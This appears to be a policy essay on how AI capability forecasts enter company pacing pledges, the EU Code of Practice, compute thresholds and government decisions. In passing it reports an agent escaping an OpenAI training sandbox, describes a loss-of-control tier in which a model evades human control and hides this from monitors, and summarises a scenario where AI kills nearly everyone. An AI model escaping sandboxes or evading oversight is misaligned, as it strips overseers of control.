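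Amodei thinks Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic can set an example only by keeping up in the race to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

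There is some evidence that the companies respond to each other. Pachocki linked to Amodei's first essay on pacing when he explained why he was publishing OpenAI's loss figures, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's. So far, though, they have responded by disclosing more, and neither has slowed down because the other did.

Rivals should take a delay more seriously if the company loses something by it, since a company with no intention of slowing down could also postpone a training run it wasn't ready to start. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The first commenter's explanation is more plausible if the delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, although releasing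 a model six weeks late could still be expensive. OpenAI says it also made a sacrifice when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox. OpenAI was responding to a safety incident, so its pause is weaker evidence that it would slow down without one.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). US antitrust law generally lets a company limit its own output but restricts agreements with competitors to do the same.

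Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait are unilateral. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea similarly, as limits that companies would "individually" adopt, although all of them would adopt the same limits. Legal risk rises as companies coordinate more closely. Economists who study cartels look for an agreed limit, a way to detect cheating and a punishment for it. Altman and Brockman left out all three. A pacing agreement would work well only if it had them.

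A shared forecast could cause trouble for the same reason. If several companies publicly expect a dangerous capability in 2028 and each announces a pause for that year, a plaintiff could argue that they used the forecast to agree on the date. The companies could answer that they had all read the same evidence. Public-signal models predict that companies in that position would converge on a date without communicating, so a court might find it hard to tell whether they had made an agreement.

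Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The kind of legislation Amodei proposes would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a waiting period set by law hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors.

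## Forecasts in official rules and government planning

A waiting period set by law applies only once a model exists. European Union officials also want companies to tell them in advance when more dangerous models will arrive.

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, puts extra duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a Code of Practice that offers one way to meet those duties. According to a Q&A by the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act by other means. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on checking whether it follows the Code. Signatories had until August 2, 2026 to implement the Code fully, and the Commission promised to treat those that fell short before then as acting in good faith. It can now fine companies that break the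 Act, so leaving out a forecast has been a serious legal risk for only four months.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. When the chapter appeared in July 2025, it went against the trend on forecasting, as OpenAI had dropped most of the forecasting rules from its own framework three months earlier.

### An estimate for each risk

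The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk based on what their models can do. Companies must define tiers for at least four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model being assessed has not reached. So far, these tiers resemble the capability thresholds in companies' voluntary frameworks, which have no dates.

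Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company also estimates, for each risk that has tiers, when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other companies, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a company's best model is at tier 1 for cyberattacks and tier 2 for biological weapons. The company must give one estimate for cyber tier 2 and another for biological tier 3. It doesn't have to say anything about AGI or its rivals. These questions are much narrower than the ones public forecasters argue over, and the company is unusually well placed to answer them because it knows what it plans to train and when.

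Measure 3.1 is weaker. It requires companies to gather background information on each risk and lists methods they could use, including web searches, interviews and forecasts of general trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy. A company could apparently leave out the trend forecasts if other methods suited the risk. It must still make the tier estimates, and use its best efforts to collect information for them by monitoring how people use its released models.

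Companies make other short-range forecasts under the Code. In its report on a model, a company describes the techniques it intends to use to develop that model over the next six months, and how later models may differ in their abilities. At least once a year, it checks whether its framework suits the models it expects to make over the following twelve months.

Under Measure 4.2, a company's tier estimates could affect what it is allowed to do. A company may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to take measures before proceeding. Suppose the safeguards for the next biological tier take nine months to build, and the company has told officials there is an even chance of reaching that tier within six. It could hardly argue later that the problem was unforeseeable. A company that had estimated "two to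 four years" would have a much stronger case. Like OpenAI's first framework, Measure 4.2 sets no probability at which a risk becomes foreseeable and no length for "soon", so its effect depends largely on how officials interpret it.

### What companies have published

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, has a section for these estimates. The company fills in the probability that it will pass its highest tier for cyberattacks within some number of months. It then gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates and its justification, assumptions and uncertainties. METR leaves all the numbers blank. For evidence on trends, it suggests the research group Epoch AI, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and companies' own scaling projects.

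One draft of the template includes a cyber tier that is well suited to forecasting. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. If a company's best model can solve two-hour challenges at the same rate, it is two doublings away. A forecaster who thinks each doubling will take four to ten months, and most likely seven, can fill in the blanks with 8, 14 and 20 months. Anyone with access to the tests could later check the forecast.

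Most tiers are harder to forecast. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, covers both the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. At the top tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can evade human control and hide this from anyone monitoring it. There is no obvious trend to extrapolate to that point.

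The tables describe what a model could do at each tier, but the document gives no dates for when OpenAI expects to reach them. OpenAI's CBRN tier 2, which concerns help for novices making known biological or chemical threats, closely resembles the High level, and OpenAI has treated its models as High since ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI counts its current models as tier 2, it must provide an estimate for tier 3. A tier 3 model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

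OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it. The duty to forecast covers only risks for which a company has defined tiers, so a company without tiers for a risk doesn't have to forecast it. The Code seems to close this loophole by letting companies use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the four it names, and manipulation is one of the four.

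The missing dates don't show that OpenAI has broken the Code. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework for the EU. Companies give the full, unredacted version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies need to publish only high-level summaries, and only when that is necessary to reduce risks. OpenAI may therefore have given the AI Office a careful estimate for every risk, but the public can't tell whether it did.

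Other companies' public statements are inconclusive. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian law and other regulations. The announcement covers the framework's tiers, safeguards and incident response, but doesn't mention forecasts. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap does give a forecast date, "as soon as early 2027", so the company evidently doesn't consider every capability forecast too sensitive to share.

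Google appears not to have written a separate compliance document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up so much that the safety buffer looks too small. To judge this, the company needs a view about the pace of progress, but it doesn't need to predict a date.

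Google DeepMind also says that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches the level in question. That is probably realistic, but it makes a forecast less useful, because a year's warning helps a company much less if it starts designing its safeguards at the end of the year. The Code requires companies to describe in advance, at least in outline, the safeguards they would need at each tier.

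### Why companies may give vague answers

We should expect companies' estimates of when they will reach a capability tier to lean late, because an early date invites immediate scrutiny. If a company tells the AI Office that it expects to reach the next biological tier in eight months, officials can ask why its safeguards aren't ready and whether it should be proceeding at all. A late date causes trouble only if it turns out wrong and somebody checks, as when a model passes the tier two years ahead of schedule and officials look up the original estimate.

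The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, also makes a wrong forecast less embarrassing. It includes a recital under which everyone understands that what companies tell the AI Office about future developments is subject to change. Without such protection, a company's lawyers would probably remove anything informative, but the recital also gives the company an excuse for a bad forecast.

Companies can avoid both problems by giving a very wide range. An estimate of "between two months and six years" seems appropriately cautious and will rarely be wrong, but it gives officials almost no help in deciding what to do this year.

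The AI Office could discourage this by scoring the estimates. Quantile loss, a standard method, penalises each percentile according to its distance from the outcome. If the event comes later than the date given for percentile *q*, the penalty is *q* times the gap. If it comes earlier, the penalty is (1 − *q*) times the gap. Suppose one company gives 6, 14 and 30 months as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, another gives 2, 14 and 72, and both reach the tier after 12 months. The first company's penalty is 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.4, and the second's is 1.0 + 1.0 + 6.0 = 8.0. Both gave the same middle estimate, so the second company's higher penalty comes entirely from its wider range.

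A single score is weak evidence of which company forecasts better, since the vaguer company would have scored higher if the tier had taken five years. Officials would need many outcomes, and each company may cross only a few tiers in a decade. Each company also judges for itself when it has crossed a tier. OpenAI has sometimes counted a threshold as crossed as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent. A company that does this should forecast when its tests will stop being reassuring, which could be a year before its models become dangerous. The earlier date is more useful for planning safeguards, but officials who compare two companies need to know which date each one is forecasting.

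### Pooling the companies' forecasts

On March 27, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and surveys experts about AI, presented at a meeting of the Code's signatories. One idea was for companies to submit forecasts twice a year, which would be pooled and anonymised. The signatories had questions about compliance.

The Code lets companies take aggregate forecasts into account, so a company could cite the pooled result in its justification. But each estimate concerns when that particular company will have a more dangerous model, so a firm that is a year behind its rivals can't simply copy the industry's median.

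It is unclear whether anything will come of the idea, and there is no public sign so far of a regular pooled survey. The signatories' next meeting was on July 17, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* doesn't mention forecasting in its summary. The AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use released models, which could help with timeline estimates as well as risk assessments. The meeting also covered clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

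Pooling would remove much of a company's reason to distort its answer. A company could submit "eight months" without drawing an inspector's attention or being embarrassed later if the answer was wrong. But pooling would also hide which companies forecast well, and a company that expects no credit for accuracy may give the job to whoever is available. The organiser could avoid this by scoring each company privately and telling it the result.

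A pooled median can also mislead the people it is meant to help. Suppose five companies expect to reach some level of cyber capability in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 30 months, so the median is 12. A government that has its defences ready in month 12 would be six months late for the first company's model and three months late for the second's. The government needs the earliest estimate, or at least the whole spread.

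If the survey simply collects the estimates that companies already owe under the Code, it could also mix forecasts of different capabilities, because each company writes its own tiers. One company might estimate when a model will help novices and another when a model will attack hardened systems unaided, and the median of those two dates wouldn't be an estimate for either capability.

The question also changes whenever a company reaches a tier. Suppose everything in the example above goes as forecast for six months. The first company reaches its tier and now estimates 24 months to the next one. The others are six months closer to theirs, at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The new median is 12 months, the same as before. An official who followed only the median would conclude that the danger was no closer, even though one company had already reached its tier and another was three months away. To avoid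 this, the survey would have to ask every company about the same fixed milestone each time.

Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. If three take part and the organiser publishes the average, each can use its own answer to work out the average of the other two. The organiser could publish rounded figures or add companies that are further from the frontier, but either change would make the result less informative to governments as well.

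### Computing thresholds as forecasts

Legislators also make forecasts when they write a number into a law, because they are assuming it will still identify the right cases until someone amends it.

Under the AI Act, officials presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those in training after the first long stage. Such a rule is attractive because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, when it can't yet know how the model will do on a test of dangerous abilities.

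The weakness is that the relationship between computation and capability keeps changing. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. Suppose that this comes equally from larger training runs and better algorithms, with a threefold gain from each, and that the largest run used 10^25 operations when legislators chose the threshold. Three years later:

- the largest run uses 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^26 operations;
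- a company can match the original model with a twenty-seventh as much, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations.

Whether the threshold is now too low or too high depends on its purpose. The European Commission defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The most advanced models now use much more compute, so a threshold meant to identify them is 27 times too low and covers many models far behind the frontier. But if legislators were worried about what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could do in 2023, the threshold is 27 times too high, because much smaller models can now do the same things.

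These growth rates are only an illustration, but the direction of both errors is fairly certain. The training total also leaves out the computing power a model uses when somebody runs it, and more of that power can often help the model solve harder problems. The Code partly compensates for this. Samwald and colleagues want companies to consider the computing power available at the time of use when they assess a model's risks.

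The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has probably held up reasonably well as a simple way to decide which companies officials should look at first, since companies at the frontier still train enormous models, but it has held up poorly as a measure of risk. Legislators didn't have a precise estimate to begin with. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, and EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December. If training compute grows threefold a year, that tenfold difference amounts to about two years of growth. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used 10^26 again in the law it passed that autumn.

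The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. This procedure is quicker, though the European Parliament and national governments can object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission's Q&A, last updated in July 2026, still gave the threshold as 10^25.

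The Code will also need correction. The AI Office has to review it at least every two years, and in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold over two years.

Some thresholds adjust automatically. Under the Code, companies have to protect their models against theft, except those less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is already free. The exemption expands whenever somebody releases a stronger open model, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. The drawback is that one developer's careless release lowers the security required of other companies.

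OpenAI points out that its voluntary Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal framework, doesn't depend on computing thresholds. A company can look directly at what its models do, but regulators have to decide whom to regulate before they have seen the test results. They will probably keep needing a crude number, such as a computing threshold, to make that decision.

### Planning without a single date

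Government departments have to make plans that depend on AI even though their experts disagree about how it will develop. In 2026 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and runs the government's foresight work, published five scenarios for the future of AI that departments can use to test their policies. Officials imagine a draft policy operating in each scenario and look for places where it would fail, without first having to agree on which scenario is most likely.

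This can postpone an argument about forecasts without removing it. Suppose a department is choosing between two employment programmes. The first is a modest retraining service with a net benefit of £20 million if AI quickly replaces many workers and £5 million in each of four slower futures. The second is an ambitious income scheme with a net benefit of £120 million in the fast future and a net loss of £30 million in each of the others. The retraining service passes the test in all five futures, while the income scheme fails in the four slower ones.

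Which option is better depends on *p*, the probability of the fast future. The retraining service's expected value is 5 + 15*p*, and the income scheme's is −30 + 150*p*, so the income scheme is better if *p* is above about 26 percent. The department therefore does need a forecast, but a much simpler one than an arrival date for AGI. Officials who think the chance is 5 percent and officials who think it is 20 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would choose retraining.

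A department could also redesign the policy. For example, it might run the retraining service now and prepare legislation for the income scheme, so that ministers could introduce the scheme within months if jobs began to disappear. Scenarios are good at prompting this kind of change. But five scenarios can seem to cover every possibility, and a policy that works in all of them may still fail in a future the writers didn't consider.

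The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's job includes analysing how AI, including technologies that could lead to AGI, is likely to develop over several time horizons, and forming a policy on systems more advanced than any that exist today. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and its mandate expires at the end of that year.

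Several horizons suit a defence ministry better than one date because its decisions last for very different lengths of time. The Pentagon can replace a software contract in a year or two, but a ship it orders now may still be in service in 2060. A forecast that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s therefore matters much more to the person designing the ship than to the person renewing the contract. The committee's short mandate is harder to defend. Unless Congress extends it, the committee will disband before March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher, and nobody will be obliged to update its analysis afterwards.

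A government could instead plan to act automatically when AI passes some test, without relying on dates or committees. Sarma and colleagues at RAND are wary of such tripwires, partly because earlier milestones had little effect on policy.

Passing a bar exam did not mean that AI could replace lawyers, so a law triggered by that milestone would have imposed restrictions because of a false alarm. If most milestones are like this, RAND is right to be cautious. But governments may also have failed to respond because nothing required them to, and each new ability soon seemed normal. In that case, this history supports deciding on the response in advance, while the ability still seems alarming.

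The better approach probably depends on how costly the response is and how easily officials can undo it. If AI agents passed a test of hacking ability, a government could reasonably have that result automatically trigger checks of its critical networks, because a false alarm would waste some money but leave the networks safer. An automatic ban on training larger models would be much harder to justify based on one test, particularly when companies can train a model to pass or fail it. For expensive measures, a legislature could require ministers to decide within, say, sixty days of the trigger whether to act, and to publish their reasons even if they choose to do nothing.

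## Policy episodes in which forecasts were given as reasons

Officials sometimes cite AI capability forecasts in their published reasons for decisions. The public record of four episodes between 2022 and 2025 is detailed enough to examine whether a different forecast would have changed the action, whether the forecast came before the decision, and whether anyone planned for the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

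### Von der Leyen's "next year"

The European Union sets its budget for seven years at a time. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (May 20, 2025), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that the next budget should be more flexible. Officials had committed 90 percent of the current one from the start, and less than 4 percent was flexible. AI was one of her examples of why this was a problem. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we" thought that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year".

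Three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) in Paris, von der Leyen had said more cautiously that "some" expected such models within a year. The Commission has not explained why she later said "we".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's access-to-documents rules to request the basis for the May statement. The Commission took about three months to answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and the chief executives of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The statement apparently did not rest on a single forecast, or on a forecaster who could be asked to defend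 it.

The ICCL also found that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission answered that its staff use AI under human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link raises the question of whether somebody gathered the sources after the request arrived rather than before the speech, though it doesn't show that a chatbot supplied the forecast.

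On November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement (the count is from MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025)), and within a week more than 200 had signed. In an extract reproduced by peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they dismiss the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They name the three executives but leave out Bengio, who does not sell AI products and has spent recent years warning about AI's dangers. The omission makes the Commission's sourcing look more commercial than it was, although three of the four people it relied on were executives.

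In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only pointing out that progress had outrun older forecasts, and that responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". This is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year", unless "approach" meant something well short of "reach". But it does fit the way von der Leyen used the forecast. Her argument for a flexible budget required expectations to have moved a long way in five years, even if the new expectation was wrong. The case would have been about as good if the experts had moved from 2050 to 2035, or had said they no longer knew. She could also point to floods, a pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

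The forecast therefore counts as a justification under the first of the three questions. The case for flexibility still stands without the sentences about AI. When the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034 that summer, von der Leyen called it "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, but nothing on the public record connects that to her expectations about AI.

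The sentence has proved more accurate than the signatories probably expected, since AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026. But nobody specified a test for "approach human reasoning", so neither side can show that it was right. The complaint about sourcing would hold even if the guess turned out to be right, because the signatories worried that Commission staff would become worse at assessing AI companies' claims just as they began to regulate those companies.

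In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two supporters of the letter, argue that the speculation had already reached policy. They cite the Commission's AI Continent plan, published a month before the speech, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also list costs, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI project and a plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The AI Continent plan does show that the speculation in the speech was not accidental. The costs are weaker evidence, because the Commission could easily have wanted both the project and the data centres even if it had expected only somewhat better chatbots.

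### Chip controls and a Manhattan Project

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Two of the officials involved have since described what they expected at the time.

Ben Buchanan, who became a White House adviser on AI, traces his conviction to 2020, when a team including Dario Amodei published a paper on scaling laws and OpenAI released GPT-3. Scaling laws describe how language models improve in a regular way as developers use more computing power and data. That summer Buchanan wrote an article urging the United States to worry less about data and more about computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls arriving at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses he believed but "couldn't prove to anyone". Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at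 the National Security Council, likewise told Sebastian Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that the administration had a theory that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would get much better and chips would matter much more.

This is a capability forecast, and it plainly came before the decision. But it extended a trend and gave no date for AGI. Buchanan insists that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". When officials argued for the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before very powerful AI. McGuire remembers that some of his colleagues were certain about scaling, while he thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". They could still agree on the controls because they all thought the return was positive "no matter what".

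That last claim is stronger than their agreement required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls cost the United States 10 in lost sales and diplomatic effort, gain it 4 by hindering Chinese weapons research, and gain it another 60 if scaling holds. With probability *p* that scaling holds, the net benefit is

60*p* − 6,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 10 percent. An official who was certain and one who thought it merely likely would both sign. If scaling had failed, though, the policy would have lost 6. For the return to be positive no matter what, the benefits unrelated to AI would have to exceed the whole cost. Buchanan seems to believe they did, but neither official puts figures on it.

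I think a different forecast of the trend would probably have changed the action, though a different forecast date almost certainly would not have. A small group spent 2021 and 2022 pushing the controls through a slow process when, as Buchanan recalls, few people cared about AI and the world was focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. It's hard to see them doing so if they had expected progress to stall. Their accounts should be read with some caution, because both men are defending their own policy after the trend held, and people in that position tend to remember having been confident for the right reasons.

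The officials allowed for technical error. In 2023 they changed the parameter that defines a restricted chip, and Buchanan wishes they had used the later one from the start. Whether the controls have worked is still disputed. Mallaby doubts their value now that Chinese models are only three to six months behind. McGuire concedes that there are large loopholes, including that Chinese companies can legally train models on American cloud services. But he expects the controls to have more effect as frontier models need more chips, so the lead could still grow. That forecast depends on the same trend continuing.

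#### Racing to AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The recommendation gives no date for AGI, but it is based on the assumptions that AGI is close enough to be worth a crash programme and that arriving first matters a great deal. One commissioner told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's nearly 800-page annual report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the US race to build it. The commission's definition would also be hard for a project manager to use, because it sets two different standards. AGI must be as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, and must also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could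 meet the first standard years before the second.

The three questions are hard to apply when there is no date and little can be checked without evidence about the rival. Nobody can say what the commissioners would have recommended under a later forecast, and they didn't set out what the programme should do if China turned out not to be racing. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent on that point. Fear of a German bomb got it started, but it continued after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

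Congress has since used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to order the Pentagon committee that will study AGI and report back, which is far less than a crash programme.

### Anthropic's advice to the White House

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for the forthcoming AI Action Plan. Anthropic wrote in them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", a forecast quoted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Redwood knows of no other AI company with an official timeline for AGI.

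Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks, tighten chip export controls, improve security at AI labs, use AI more in its own work and prepare for AI's effects on the economy. It also asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of electric power for AI by 2027.

The power target is the request that depends most on the forecast. If powerful AI were coming in 2037, there would be no public reason to build all that capacity by 2027, though a company short of computing power would have its own reasons to want it. The case for export controls hardly depends on the date. Tarun Chhabra, who explained Anthropic's position in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, argued that the race to the frontier depends on power, talent and chips, and that hardware will be America's advantage "for the next several years". He was among the officials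 who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, well before Anthropic sent its forecast to the government.

Comparing the forecast with export policy over time gives a rough check on whether it changed what the government did. Anthropic kept to about the same prediction from March until at least September 2025. Over roughly that period, as McGuire recounts, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April and reversed itself in July. In December it agreed to sell the more powerful H200. Since the forecast stayed about the same, it can't explain these reversals, though it might still have helped someone argue their case.

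#### What Anthropic had predicted

In its analysis, Redwood mainly tries to work out what would make the prediction false. Anthropic had described "powerful AI" as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, and Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* added that such a system could work alone for weeks and that a company could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood infers that the system could automate all or nearly all of AI research, most of the scientific research that people can do remotely at any given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will count the prediction as false.

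Because Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, Redwood also reconstructed a path to powerful AI by March 2027. It compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60 percent of its original length.

| Date | What AI would be able to do inside the company | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | Almost 3 times |
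| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | All or nearly all research engineering | Not needed |
| February 2027 | All or nearly all AI research | Not needed |

Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. Its main reason was that, on METR's trend, AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with a 50 percent success rate by the end of 2026, which is far from automating research engineering. Redwood expected engineers to work perhaps twice as fast by early 2027.

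Events so far don't fit either picture neatly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks when working without help, which is far behind the September row. But METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic is for the overall pace of AI progress, which is harder to double than the speed of engineers.

It was also unclear how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50 percent, but elsewhere the company or Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. Redwood settled on about 50 percent. The probability matters because, by the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent is well worth taking at 50 percent but not at 6 percent. Anthropic's later Frontier Safety Roadmap uses the softer word "plausible" for a similar event as soon as early 2027. The definitions differ, so one can't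 tell whether the company became less confident or only more careful.

The forecast came before the submission, and its date probably affected the urgency of the requests more than their content. Anthropic gave the government no probability and, as far as Redwood could find, few interim signs to watch for. An official who wanted to know by mid-2026 whether to keep planning for 2027 would have had to do what Redwood did.

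### *AI 2027* in Washington

*AI 2027* came out a month after Anthropic's submission and reached a much larger audience. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and at least some people keep control.

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government is the US vice president, JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked about pausing, Vance worried that China might not pause as well. He had already told the Paris summit in February, two months before the scenario appeared, that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The scenario can't have caused that position, and reading it apparently didn't change his mind.

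A vice president is known to have read the scenario, but I know of no public evidence that it changed a decision. Such evidence could be a draft that changed after officials read the scenario, a memo that relied on it, or an official who admitted to having changed course. Admirers have tended to assume that it did change a decision because they hope so, and critics because they fear so. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the scenario had no effect, since a scenario can make officials readier to take the next warning seriously, and that kind of effect leaves no written record.

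### One forecast and several policies

People who agree on a timeline often disagree about what to do. Vance, for example, could accept the timeline in *AI 2027* and still disagree with the paper about how to respond.

| Who | What they conclude from AGI being near | What else they have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| USCC | Race to build it | America can control what it builds, and coming second would be worse |
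| Writers of *AI 2027* | Slow down | Nobody yet knows how to control it, and rivals can be slowed or persuaded |
| Opponents of regulation | Leave companies alone | Rules would cost America its lead and buy little safety |
| Von der Leyen | Keep money uncommitted | Plans made now will soon be out of date |

The choice of policy depends mostly on the last column. A short timeline raises the stakes and reduces the time available, but it doesn't determine what a government should do. People can also combine the policies. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall suggests there may be only three years left to act, and uses this to argue for export controls, faster military use of AI, diplomacy with China and, if necessary, nationalisation. Some of these conflict, since a government that is visibly arming itself with AI will find it harder to persuade China to hold back.

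When Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* interviewed Buchanan for *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he was frustrated that people would announce the most transformative technology in history, due in two or three years, and then propose so little. Buchanan answered that his team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office. That is a respectable answer if the foundation is useful under many policies, as chip controls might be, but it leaves the hardest choice to somebody else. Understanding AI responded to the interview with a piece titled *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, which is a fair description of the problem.

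If a forecast is compatible with racing, pausing and doing nothing, citing it explains very little about why an official chose one of them. The official's view of China or of regulation usually predicts that choice better.

### Whose interests a short timeline serves

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen made the more general charge that short timelines help AI companies raise money and influence governments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, has extended it to forecasters outside the companies. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, he wrote that such material is practically marketing for companies that want people to believe AGI is imminent. *AI 2027* was meant as a warning, but an investor may read it as a reason to buy.

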